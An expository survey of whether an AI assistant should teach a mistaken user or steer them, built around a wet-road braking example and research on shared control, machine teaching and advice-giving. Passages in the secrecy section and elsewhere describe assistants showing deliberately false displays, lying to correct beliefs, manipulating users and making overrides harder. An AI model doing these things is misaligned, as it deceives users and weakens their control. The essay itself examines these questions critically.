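# Teaching users or steering them: two strategies for an AI assistant whose user is mistaken

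## When an assistant knows that its user is mistaken

An AI assistant sometimes has more accurate information about a task than the person it is helping. A diagnostic program may have the records of a million patients, and a car's computer may measure how much grip the tyres have left. When the person is mistaken, the assistant can teach or steer. Teaching aims to make the person's beliefs about how the world works more accurate. Steering improves the result while leaving the mistaken beliefs in place, either by replacing the person's actions or by arranging what the person sees or responds to.

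Suppose a driver on a wet road believes the car will stop in 30 metres at its present speed, when it needs 50. According to *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* in the Highway Code, Britain's official guidance, stopping distances in the wet are at least double those on dry roads. The Code's typical dry figure at 30 mph is 23 metres, so a car going slightly faster needs roughly 50 in the rain. *Weather warning for roads as research uncovers extent of dangerous driving*, a press release from the road safety charity Brake, reports that more than two thirds of 2,000 UK drivers surveyed in March 2020 underestimated stopping distances in the wet. Four in ten thought a wet road adds about 50%, and one in ten thought it adds nothing. For a car that needs 50 metres in the wet, those beliefs imply about 37 and 25 metres, so the driver's estimate of 30 is realistic.

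People also guess too high. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) reports a poll of 10,030 AA members. Their average answer for the typical stopping distance at 30 mph was 59 metres, while the Highway Code gives 23.

The car can help a driver who wrongly believes it will stop within 30 metres by braking before the driver asks, or by picking a lower speed or a quiet road where a 20-metre error does no harm. These are all forms of steering, because they get the driver home safely without correcting the belief. The car can also teach the driver, for example by suggesting a firm stop on an empty stretch of wet road and then displaying the distance.

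Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, make the same distinction using the example of a novice cook who is about to microwave a raw egg. An assistant can reply "Stop. Use a pot to boil the egg instead," which saves the microwave. Or it can explain that pressure builds up inside a sealed, liquid-filled shell until it bursts. A cook who understands the explanation will also pierce a potato before microwaving it. Much of the argument for teaching is that people apply the same belief in many situations, including ones the assistant didn't anticipate.

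### Decisions, beliefs and evidence

Most formal work treats these situations as sequential decision problems, in which a person acts, the world changes, and the person acts again. The *state* is whatever matters at a given moment, here the car's speed, the gap ahead and the wetness of the road. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as pressing the brake. The *transition model*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the person takes action a in state s. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, high for a smooth stop and very low for a collision. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every state, such as "brake when the gap falls to 35 metres".

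Rewards arrive over time, so the sum also needs a *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by δ to the power t. At δ = 0.9, a benefit ten trips away counts for about 35% as much as the same benefit now; at δ = 0.99, it counts for about 90%. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025), which studies a program that selects diagnostic tests for a doctor, calls this number the program's *patience*. Suppose that, compared with steering, a lesson makes today's trip worse for the driver by c, through lost time and a nasty moment, and makes every later trip better by b. Teaching is the better choice when b(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals bδ/(1 − δ), is larger than c. If c is three times b, an assistant should teach if its patience is above 0.75 and steer if it is below.

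A person's *internal model* is their set of beliefs about how the world works, including what their own actions will cause. The driver's internal model contains a transition model in which braking takes 30 metres on this road. Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, distinguishes two sources of error. A person may misread the state, as when the driver thinks a wet road is dry, or may read the state correctly but misjudge what an action will do, as when the driver sees that the road is wet but thinks rain makes little difference. Someone who wants to correct the driver should know which error the driver is making.

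*Bayesian updating* is the standard mathematical account of how beliefs should change with evidence. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true, or p(h | o) ∝ p(h) p(o | h). Suppose the driver gives 80% to "30 metres" and 20% to "50 metres". Distances are hard to judge from behind a wheel, so a hard stop might feel alarmingly long 70% of the time if the truth is 50 metres and 10% of the time if it is 30. After one alarming stop, "50 metres" has a weight of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and "30 metres" has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of the correct hypothesis, "50 metres", has risen from 20% to 0.14/0.22, or about 64%. A second alarming stop raises it to 92%.

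Suppose a driver who began 99% sure of the 30 metres gets the same lesson. After one alarming stop, this driver gives the true distance a probability of about 7%, and it takes three stops to get past even odds. An assistant that plans lessons therefore needs a *learner model*, a set of assumptions about what a person believes and how new evidence changes those beliefs. To brake early, the car needs no learner model, only the true stopping distance and a fair guess at where the driver wants to stop. Choosing a road where the driver's error is harmless takes more information, because the car must have some idea of what the error is.

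Teaching someone a true fact can make their decisions worse, as figures from the two surveys illustrate. A driver might believe, like the average AA member, that a car needs 59 metres to stop from 30 mph on a dry road, and also share the popular belief that rain adds half. This driver expects to need nearly 90 metres in the wet, where the Code's rule gives a minimum of 46, and so leaves far too much room. If the driver learns only that the correct dry figure is 23 metres, the wet-road estimate drops to about 35, and the driver leaves dangerously little room.

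### Acting well on a wrong model

A driver who believes the car will stop in 30 metres and starts to brake 35 metres from the stop line has left a sensible margin of 5 metres. But the car needs 50 metres, so it slides 15 metres past the line. The driver made a good choice based on a mistaken belief about the stopping distance.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) generalize this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, arguing that actions that look poor in the real world may be near-optimal under the person's internal model. In their formula, a person in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is roughly the total future reward the person expects from the action. The person works out Q using the transition model in their head instead of the real one, so it depends on how they believe actions change the state. They are more likely to pick actions that look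 better to them, but a false belief can make the wrong action look better. In the study, people playing a lunar-landing video game behaved as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed.

A mistaken driver brakes late by a similar amount every time it rains, whereas an inattentive driver brakes late on one day and early on the next, whether the road is wet or dry. Other drivers simply have different preferences: one who knows to brake at 50 metres but brakes at 35 anyway evidently does not much mind where the car stops.

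A single observation often fits several explanations of a person's behavior. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. The walker may have avoided the direct route because it passes a doughnut shop and they don't trust their own willpower. They may have been wandering at random, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. An assistant has to choose among such explanations before it can help, because a careless person may need only a reminder, while "correcting" a person with unusual goals means overruling them.

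Both Hiranaka and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues make the strong assumption that people act more or less rationally on their internal models. Frightened or exhausted drivers act against their own beliefs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a person may also know the true physics and still plan with a simpler version, because the true one takes too much mental effort. A driver can recite the Code's rule about wet roads in a written test and then brake as if the road were dry. Repeating the rule will not help this driver much, because the belief that needs correcting is the one the driver uses while braking.

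### Secrecy, honesty and delegation

Some steering is deceptive, but it can also be done openly. A car that brakes early can show a light whenever it does so, and the driver can have asked for the feature. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for assistance through augmented-reality equipment, requires guidance to be transparent (users can tell what the system is guiding and why), adaptive (it fades as their competence stabilizes) and negotiable (they can slow, pause or override it). Noti and colleagues give an even milder example. Many weather apps display humidity, which people know how to read, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel. Users of these apps learn nothing about the dew point, though they aren't being deceived.

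However, hidden steering can strengthen the mistake it works around. Suppose the car brakes early and the driver does not notice. The stop feels comfortable, as it would if 30 metres were enough. On the numbers above, one such stop raises the driver's confidence in the false hypothesis from 80% to 92%. A driver who sees the light come on has less reason to draw the wrong conclusion.

In a harder case, an experiment with the lunar-landing game, Reddy built an assistant that exaggerated the on-screen tilt indicator. Players then kept the craft more level. The exaggeration may have helped because players tended to underestimate tilt. This counts as steering because it made their belief about the craft at that moment more accurate but left their habit of misreading the instrument unchanged. It also works by displaying a false value, which raises the question of whether it is manipulation. Noti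 and colleagues discuss programs that choose which information a doctor sees. They find no formal distinction between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating them, and observe that people judge the two quite differently depending on context.

This worry applies to teaching too. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that the mathematics of choosing examples to bring a learner to a target belief also covers persuasion and attacks that corrupt the data a computer learns from. They distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every example correctly, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label. Consider a driver who discounts every official warning by a sixth. To get this driver to believe the true figure of 50 metres, the car would have to announce 60. That is teaching by the definition above, since the driver ends up with a true belief,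 but it is also a lie. Whether an assistant is honest is therefore a separate question from whether it teaches or steers, and an objection to steering that is really an objection to secrecy will also apply to some teaching.

An assistant that selects information also can't easily avoid shaping its user's beliefs. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, describe a doctor whose program always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia. The doctor never sees an oxygen reading, so never learns how much weight to give one.

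Users may also delegate a task without being mistaken about it. A tired driver who knows about the 50 metres may still switch on automatic braking, and the assistant then has no mistaken belief to correct or work around. But delegation can look just like ignorance from the outside, and an assistant that confuses the two will lecture people on what they already know. This happened in a 20-person trial by Hiranaka and colleagues, where the average session included 1.90 tips that were new to the user and 1.64 that were not.

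### Four research traditions and their disputes

Several lines of research that began with different problems bear on this question. Machine teaching, which Zhu and colleagues survey, assumes a teacher who knows the answer and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a given learner to it. Tutoring systems estimate what a student has mastered, and one branch, which goes back to Brown and VanLehn's 1980 repair theory, treats errors as the systematic use of a faulty procedure. Reddy traces shared control, in which a person and a machine operate a device together, to Ray Goertz's remote manipulator of 1949. Human-aware planning deals with robots that puzzle the people around them. When a person has a wrong model of the robot, the robot can explain itself or choose a plan that makes sense to the person anyway. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines such a plan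 as one whose cost in the person's model is close to the lowest possible in that model. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) treats the choice between explaining and adapting the plan as a trade-off. The person in that work is mistaken about the robot rather than the road, but the robot's choice is much like the assistant's choice between teaching and steering.

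To compare the strategies, one has to measure both a person's *assisted performance*, which is how well they do while help is available, and their *unassisted performance*, which is how well they do after it is removed, for instance in a hire car without automatic braking. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), a system for workplace training, uses the education researcher Pea's idea that withdrawing support separates learning from continuing to perform with help. Driving researchers have adopted the same test. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) tracked 18 drivers in a simulator both during and after assistance, and in *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), drivers who trained with full assistance ended up less skilled than those whose assistance faded.

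Much of the disagreement is about how much unassisted performance should count. A defender of steering may argue that drivers don't need to learn about tyre grip if every car will soon brake for itself. A defender of teaching can reply that equipment fails, and that drivers also ride bicycles and cross roads in front of other people's cars. Other disputes depend more on evidence. Showing that two or three examples can correct an ideal learner doesn't show that they correct a person. It is also unclear whether later gains outweigh the errors people make while learning. An assistant may misjudge the driver or have the wrong stopping distance itself, so the choice of strategy depends partly on which does more damage in those cases. Long reliance on help may also weaken skills the driver once had.

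Noti and colleagues suggest that in an emergency it may be best to work with the beliefs a person already has, even if the person could learn better ones. Few would disagree when a lorry has stopped 40 metres ahead. Most driving is not an emergency, though, and on an ordinary wet evening the choice between teaching the driver and lightly applying the brakes depends heavily on the assistant's patience. In Noti and colleagues' model, whoever deploys the assistant sets the value of this patience, and for a car that would normally be the manufacturer.

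## The case for steering: helping without changing the person's beliefs

Someone who hires a car for a wet weekend may never drive it in the rain again. A lesson about its stopping distance would take time and frighten the driver, who would have few later trips on which to use it, whereas a car that brakes early helps on the first trip. The rule that teaching is better when bδ/(1 − δ) exceeds c assumes that the trips never end. If only n trips remain after the lesson, its benefit is b(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ), where b is the gain on each trip. That total is less than nb however patient the assistant is. So if c is three times b, the lesson can't be worth giving to a driver with three wet trips left.

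Time can also be short within a single task. According to a review Reddy quotes, operator errors were the main cause of poor performance at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for remotely operated robots. The review added that people make such errors under pressure, especially without extensive training. Reddy's other examples include robotic surgery, remote truck driving and prosthetic limbs controlled through a brain implant. Someone with a new prosthetic hand wants to pick up a cup today and knows what success looks like, but doesn't have an accurate idea of how the hand will respond. The hand's computer may already have an accurate model of this.

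Another argument for steering is that it can help people who know the truth but plan with a simpler rule. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to predict how objects move when they must combine several kinds of information. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed and also depends on tyres, load and slope. A driver who could work this out at a desk can't do so while approaching a junction, and reasonably uses a rule of thumb. Explaining the physics again wouldn't help. To steer this driver, the car only needs to identify which rule of thumb the driver is using.

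A teacher could answer that lessons don't have to cover the full physics, because a driver can use a short rule like "double the gap in rain." The argument for steering is therefore strongest where no short rule is accurate enough, as with a spacecraft that drifts, tilts and falls at the same time.

### Producing the result the person expected

The 2018 method of Reddy and colleagues begins by estimating a user's internal model from their actions. A program that learns how a machine behaves normally has records of the state, the action and what happened next. Here there is no record of what the user *expected* to happen next, so the program has to infer it from the user's choices.

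Suppose the program knows the goal of some practice tasks, such as stopping just before a line, and so knows the reward R for each outcome. A user whose internal transition model is T then values an action according to the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a).

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the immediate reward the user expects from it plus the discounted value of the state the user expects to reach. The discount factor is γ in this literature instead of δ. The value of a state, V(s), is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions. This is a smoothed version of the value of the best available action.

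The soft Bellman equation links belief to behavior, because T determines Q, and the chance of each action is, as before, proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). *Inverse soft Q-learning* works backwards from the behavior. It looks for the T and Q that make the recorded actions most probable, on the condition that Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for that T. Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult, so Reddy and colleagues use the *penalty method*, which turns it into a cost. They minimize

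−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ e(s, a)².

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the fitted user would take the recorded action, and e(s, a) is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The first sum is large if the fitted user would rarely have done what the real user did. The second is large if Q and T are far from satisfying the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets the weight on this second sum.

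One task isn't enough to infer the person's beliefs. If they always head for the same target, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain everything they do. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, each with its own Q, and fit a single T to all of them. They can also restrict T to outcomes that some real action could produce, so the fitted user may confuse the effects of two buttons but can't expect a button to jump straight to the target.

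In one simulation, the user steered a dot as though the arrow keys set its velocity. They set its acceleration, so the dot kept overshooting its target. The method correctly inferred the user's belief that inertia did not exist, though it had 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks. Real people's intuitions about projectiles also tend to neglect inertia.

A car could use the same approach to estimate what its driver believes about stopping distance. On wet roads, the driver repeatedly starts to brake about 35 metres from the line. Someone who wanted to stop before the line and knew the car needed 50 metres would be very unlikely to brake that late. Braking at 35 metres is close to ideal for someone who believes the car needs 30, so the estimate of the driver's belief settles near 30 metres.

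In the second half of the method, *internal-to-real dynamics transfer*, the program replaces the user's action with the one whose real result is closest to the result the user expected:

a = argmin D_KL(T_internal(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a)).

D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. For expected probabilities p and real probabilities q, it is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q match. At this stage, the program needs only the user's expectation of where they will be a moment from now, not their goal.

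Suppose the tyres have enough grip to stop the car sooner, and it takes 50 metres only because the driver presses the pedal as lightly as on a dry road. The driver expects strong slowing with probability 0.8 and mild slowing with probability 0.2. On the wet road, a light press produces these with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and a firm press with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence from the driver's expectations is about 0.83 for the light press and 0.03 for the firm one, so the car brakes firmly and stops in roughly the distance the driver expected.

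The same rule fails, however, if 50 metres is the shortest stop the tyres allow. A driver who starts braking at 35 metres can't stop in time, even by braking harder. Before that point the driver is holding a steady speed, which has exactly the effect the driver expects. Because the rule compares results only one step ahead, it triggers no correction until it is too late.

A second use of the fitted model avoids this problem. A driver who brakes at 35 metres and expects to need 30 evidently wants to stop 5 metres short of the line. Once the car has inferred that goal, it can plan with the true stopping distance of 50 metres and start braking at 55. A standard method that assumed the driver knew the true distance would conclude that the driver likes to stop 15 metres past the line. In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues found that the standard method failed to learn what a misguided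 user wanted, while the version with the fitted internal model succeeded. Both uses depend on inferring the internal model correctly, which is harder with real people.

### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people tried the assistance in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. After 9 to 18 practice games, each person played 45 games with help and 45 without. Reddy and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition. For participants who started with help, the program had no unassisted games of their own to learn from, so it used those of earlier participants. A later fit to each person's own games gave the same internal model. The players apparently shared one misconception, so the study is weak evidence that the method can tailor help to individuals.

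To find that misconception, the program compared 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters. Game speed mattered most. The players' actions made more sense for a game that ran slower than the real one and had weaker forces.

With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Reddy and colleagues plot each player's rates and don't state averages, but the differences were large compared with the variation between players. The F statistics, which measure this, were 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, and about 5 would have been statistically significant. The craft flew 30% slower on average with help. Players also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which let them stabilize the craft with quick bursts from different thrusters.

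They also rated their agreement with a series of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
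| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The third row is perhaps the study's best evidence for steering. Players felt that the craft did what they intended far more often, even though the program was replacing their key presses. People who object that steering takes control away from the user need to account for this result, because control over the buttons is of little use to someone who can't predict what the buttons do.

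The ratings for improvement and understanding are harder to interpret. With help, the craft behaved more as the players had assumed it would, so they could feel that they understood the physics without having changed their minds about it. The order varied, so some players had help first and then played without it. But Reddy and colleagues report only results that combine the two orders, so we can't tell whether these players did better on their own than those who hadn't yet had help. Even with help, players disagreed on average with the statement that they hadn't crashed.

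### Planning around a mistaken partner

An assistant can also plan around choices that the person has not yet made. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistant and a person who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The assistant has a correct model of how their actions change the world, but the person's model may be wrong. The assistant commits to a policy first. The person sees this policy and chooses the one that would be the best reply if the person's model were correct. An assistant that knows the person's model can predict the reply and choose its own policy accordingly.

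Suppose a car controls the gap to the vehicle ahead on a wet road, and the driver can override it with the accelerator. The safe gap is 50 metres, but the driver thinks 30 is enough and regards anything more as wasted time. Overriding is a nuisance, so the driver tolerates up to 12 metres more than that. If the car is set to keep 50 metres, the driver takes over and closes the gap to 30, but if it is set to 42, the driver leaves it alone.

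Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that three utilities, all calculated with the correct model, always come in the same order. The jointly optimal policy, in which assistant and person both do what is really best, has the highest utility and here keeps 50 metres. The best commitment the assistant can make given the person's actual beliefs comes second and keeps 42 metres. The naive plan, in which the assistant acts as though the person shared its model, comes last and keeps 30. The order holds because no pair of policies can beat the best pair, and the naive plan is one of the commitments the assistant could have chosen in the second case. Two or all three utilities may be equal, so one can't tell from the ordering how much an assistant gains by knowing the person's beliefs.

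A bound on the loss is meant to help with that. The naive plan falls short of the jointly optimal utility by at most

2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖/(1 − γ)².

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ is calculated by taking the state and actions for which the models differ most and adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities for each next state. Shifting 5 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives a gap of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.01 = 18. This is uninformative, because a reward of at most 1 per step adds up to no more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The bound only becomes informative here when the gap is below about 0.056, a shift of less than 3 percentage points. The driver is almost certain that braking at 35 metres will work, when it almost certainly won't, so the gap is near its maximum of 2.

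A more useful version of the bound replaces the difference in beliefs with the difference in behavior, weighted by how much the person's actions affect what happens. A driver who believes the 30-metre figure but keeps a 60-metre gap out of habit loses nothing by the mistake. Many false beliefs may be like this, and the assistant would not need to correct them or work around them.

Another theorem gives a sufficient condition for the assistant to do better than the naive plan. The guaranteed gain is larger when the person strongly prefers their current reply and when they think the assistant's change of policy makes little difference to the world. The assistant therefore has the most freedom to change its policy when the person considers its actions unimportant. This also gives it a good opportunity to manipulate them.

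Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Dimitrakakis and colleagues approximate it by working backwards from the final step. For each action the person might take, they calculate the assistant's best randomized policy among those that make the person prefer that action. They then keep the policy that scores highest.

The setup also assumes that the person knows the assistant's policy and responds to it perfectly. Dimitrakakis and colleagues justify this as the result of a period of adaptation, such as a driver's first months with a new car. But those months would also give the driver evidence about wet roads, and in the model the person's beliefs about the world, μ₂, never change.

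### Intervention games

To test their approach, Dimitrakakis and colleagues simulated *intervention games*, in which a person can override the assistant but incurs a penalty for doing so. In one game, a car and driver share control on a motorway where the faster lanes are riskier. The driver overestimates the chance of an accident and wants to travel in a lane that is too slow. In the other, the person and the assistant must find food on a five-by-five grid while keeping a shelter from collapsing, and the person overestimates how often moves go wrong.

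Assistants that planned around the person's mistake did considerably better than naive ones in both games. They also did better than an assistant that adopted the person's false model as its own. When overriding took little effort, the naive assistant did worst. It chose the fast lane, the driver overrode it, and the car ended up in the slow lane anyway. An assistant that shared the driver's error would have picked the slow lane from the start, saving the driver the effort of intervening.

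The simulated people could not learn, so teaching was not an option, and the comparison was only between ways of acting on a false belief that stays false. In one condition, however, both parties had the correct model, as they would after an instant, effortless lesson. The difference between this condition and the best steering is therefore the most that a lesson could have added. That difference grew with the person's error, but shrank as the penalty for overriding rose, because the person interfered less. In a model like this, a manufacturer could raise total utility by making the override harder to use, though few drivers would consider that help.

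Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested a gentler way of handling disagreement. Their 51 participants used a joystick to direct a robotic arm that was clearing two bottles off a table. Each participant chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then programmed the arm to treat the other one as the better choice. The arm began to move towards that other bottle and estimated the participant's *adaptability*, the probability that they would switch to its goal. If they kept pushing the joystick the other way, the arm moved to their bottle instead.

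With this arm, 12 of 16 people went to the better bottle in at least one of three trials. When the arm simply followed the person's preference, 2 of 17 changed their goal. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between these two groups. People trusted the arm that could give in more than they trusted a third version, which ignored the joystick and always went to the better bottle. It seems a machine can redirect many people without explaining itself or losing their trust, provided it yields to those who insist. The comparison with the third version is flawed, though, because Nikolaidis and colleagues had warned the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", which may have made its disobedience easier to forgive.

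### Changing what the person sees

The exaggerated tilt indicator came from *assistive state estimation*, a more general method that Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, designed for people who draw wrong conclusions from what they see. The assistant estimates the current state, predicts what the user would conclude from each thing it could display, and displays whatever would bring the user's beliefs closest to its own, again measured by KL divergence. As before, it learns how the user reasons by looking back at completed tasks and finding the beliefs that would make the user's actions sensible.

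The resulting belief is true, which makes this a borderline case of steering. Reddy and colleagues tried the method on 12 people in four tasks, and the form of the help differed a good deal between them:

- In an image task, people had to recognize a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time. The assistant chose which row to reveal next, and accuracy was 74.2%, against 71.7% when rows appeared in random order.
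- In a racing game, the video feed kept freezing. The assistant filled the gaps with its own predictions of the current view, and people stayed on the road more.
- In a navigation task, people had to work out where they were from short descriptions of nearby objects. The program learned which objects were missing from their mental map and stopped mentioning them, so people reached the goal faster.
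- In the lander game, the program fitted the exaggeration of the tilt to each player.

Choosing which true landmark to mention is hardly objectionable, and a good human guide does the same. Only the lander's display was deliberately wrong. Something other than better beliefs may also explain the gains, since Reddy and colleagues could not observe what participants believed. They could observe the beliefs of simulated users navigating a house. The average probability these users gave to their true position rose from about 18% to 49%, and their success rate rose from 73% to 100%.

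Whether the method suits the driver depends on the kind of mistake. If the driver thinks a wet road is dry, an exaggerated warning light could lead them to believe correctly that it is wet. Another driver may see the water but misjudge how it affects braking. To get this driver to brake 55 metres from the stop line, the car would have to display the line as 35 metres away, which adds a false belief about distance to the false belief about braking. The two errors cancel only while the driver holds both. If the driver later learns the true stopping distance and keeps the same 5-metre margin, the altered display will make them brake 75 metres from the line.

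### When the user can reject the advice

Many assistants can only make suggestions and can't press the brake or alter the display themselves. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. They prove that advice that would be ideal if always followed can be arbitrarily worse than no advice, even when the person rarely departs from it, because the plan may rely on a later step that the person doesn't take.

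People often reject advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a program's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. They also describe a study in Alibaba's warehouses, where Sun and colleagues changed the box sizes a program recommended for orders where workers were likely to reject the original suggestion. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Steering succeeded commercially here, although some of the workers had been right to disagree, because they knew that certain items would fold or squash and the program did not account for this.

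*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example of how good advice goes wrong, restated here for the driver. A quiet road is worth 0.5. The motorway is worth 1 if the driver keeps a long gap, and −1 if not. Without advice, the driver takes the quiet road. On the motorway, the driver would choose between a long and a short gap at random. The car recommends the motorway and then the long gap, and the driver accepts each suggestion with probability α.

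With probability 1 − α the driver ignores the first suggestion and gets 0.5. With probability α the driver joins the motorway. There, accepting the second suggestion earns 1, and choosing at random earns 0 on average, so the motorway is worth α. The total is

(1 − α)/2 + α².

At α = 0.25 this comes to 0.4375, which is less than the driver would get with no advice. The advice is better than no advice only when α is above one half. For a less compliant driver, the car should recommend the quiet road, even though the motorway followed by a long gap would be better.

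In practice the assistant won't know α. Dieckow and Murena's program starts with a range of possibilities for how often the user accepts advice and what they do otherwise, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each response. Unlike the multi-view decision process, it does not assume that the user replies rationally. In a simulated grid world with users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did about as well as a program that was given the user's habits in advance. In another experiment, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would listen. When simulated users grew less receptive with each suggestion, the program saved its advice for when it mattered most. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested it with people.

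Other recent systems steer users while taking some account of why they are mistaken. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who reason well from decayed memories, like someone searching the wrong rooms for a phone. In a simulated maze, the assistant learns when a reminder is enough and when a user with a very poor memory needs direct instructions. The household robot in *MindHelper* (2026) intervenes only when a false belief gets in the person's way. When a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator and hands it to him.

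Reddy's thesis also contains a version of steering that doesn't infer beliefs. The program learns from human feedback how to adjust a pilot's commands, with few assumptions about why the pilot errs. When four people used it to land a small drone, they tended to turn the camera towards the target themselves and then let the program do most of the flying. Dragan, who worked on both lander studies, has since tried teaching as well. With Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), Dragan used a robotic arm to teach people to operate it better.

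## The case for teaching: how few examples can correct a belief

A driver who learns the true stopping distance can use it on every later trip, in any similar car, while a car that steers has to help again on every wet trip and can't help a driver who has moved to another car. The driver needs the lesson only once, and it may be short, because a teacher who already knows the answer can pick examples that leave little room for doubt.

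Sometimes the car need only announce "50 metres". But that won't help a driver who can recite the Code's rule and still brakes too late, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who knows where the boundaries between rock types lie but can only convey them by showing students well-chosen rocks.

### Finding a cut-off

Suppose the driver wants to know the shortest gap from which the car can stop in the wet, and knows only that it is between 0 and 100 metres. The driver practises in front of a row of cones, and each stop either succeeds or fails. If the starting gaps are random, it takes about 100 stops to locate the cut-off to within a metre, because 100 random gaps are about a metre apart on average. If the driver always tests the middle of the remaining range, each stop halves that range, and seven are enough. If the cut-off is 50 metres and the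 car already has that figure, it can teach the driver with only two examples, a stop from 49.5 metres that fails and one from 50.5 that succeeds.

Finding a cut-off to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε random examples, about log₂(1/ε) questions chosen by the learner, or two examples chosen by a teacher. For ε = 0.001, Zhu and colleagues give roughly 1,000, 10 and 2.

But a real driver can't tell 49.5 metres from 50.5. Zhu (2013) allows for this in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* by treating two examples as harder to absorb the more alike they are. If the effort is c divided by the distance between them, the best pair is c apart. The car might do better to show a failure from 45 metres and a success from 55, even though the driver's belief would be less precise.

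The longer a lesson is, the more patient an assistant must be for the lesson to be worth giving. By the earlier rule, if the driver loses c during the lesson and gains b on each later trip, the assistant's patience must be above c/(b + c). Suppose the driver loses as much at each practice stop as the corrected belief will gain on one later trip. Then the assistant's patience must be above 0.99 for a lesson of 100 stops, 0.875 for seven stops and 0.67 for two.

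### Counting the examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define a measure of how many examples a teacher needs. A *concept* is a rule that answers yes or no in every case, and a *concept class* is the set of rules that the learner considers possible. A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of correctly answered cases that fits this concept and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the number of examples needed for its hardest concept:

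TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

Shinohara and Miyano independently developed the same basic idea. Both pairs of researchers assume a learner who drops every concept that contradicts an example and may choose any of the rest.

Suppose a driver knows that at most one of four road surfaces becomes slippery in the rain. There are five possibilities:

| Concept | Asphalt | Concrete | Cobbles | Painted lines |
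|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only asphalt is slippery | yes | no | no | no |
| Only concrete is slippery | no | yes | no | no |
| Only cobbles are slippery | no | no | yes | no |
| Only painted lines are slippery | no | no | no | yes |
| None is slippery | no | no | no | no |

If only cobbles are slippery, one skid on cobbles rules out the other four rows. If none of the surfaces is slippery, as in the last row, the car has to demonstrate a safe stop on all four, since any surface it leaves out might be the slippery one. The teaching dimension is therefore 4, the highest possible for five concepts, because a teacher can always rule out at least one wrong concept with each example. Without the last row, it would be 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class with the highest possible teaching dimension contains a single concept whose removal lowers it to 1. A bound in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension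 is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) implies that one example is enough even with the last row, if the learner considers how the teacher chooses examples.

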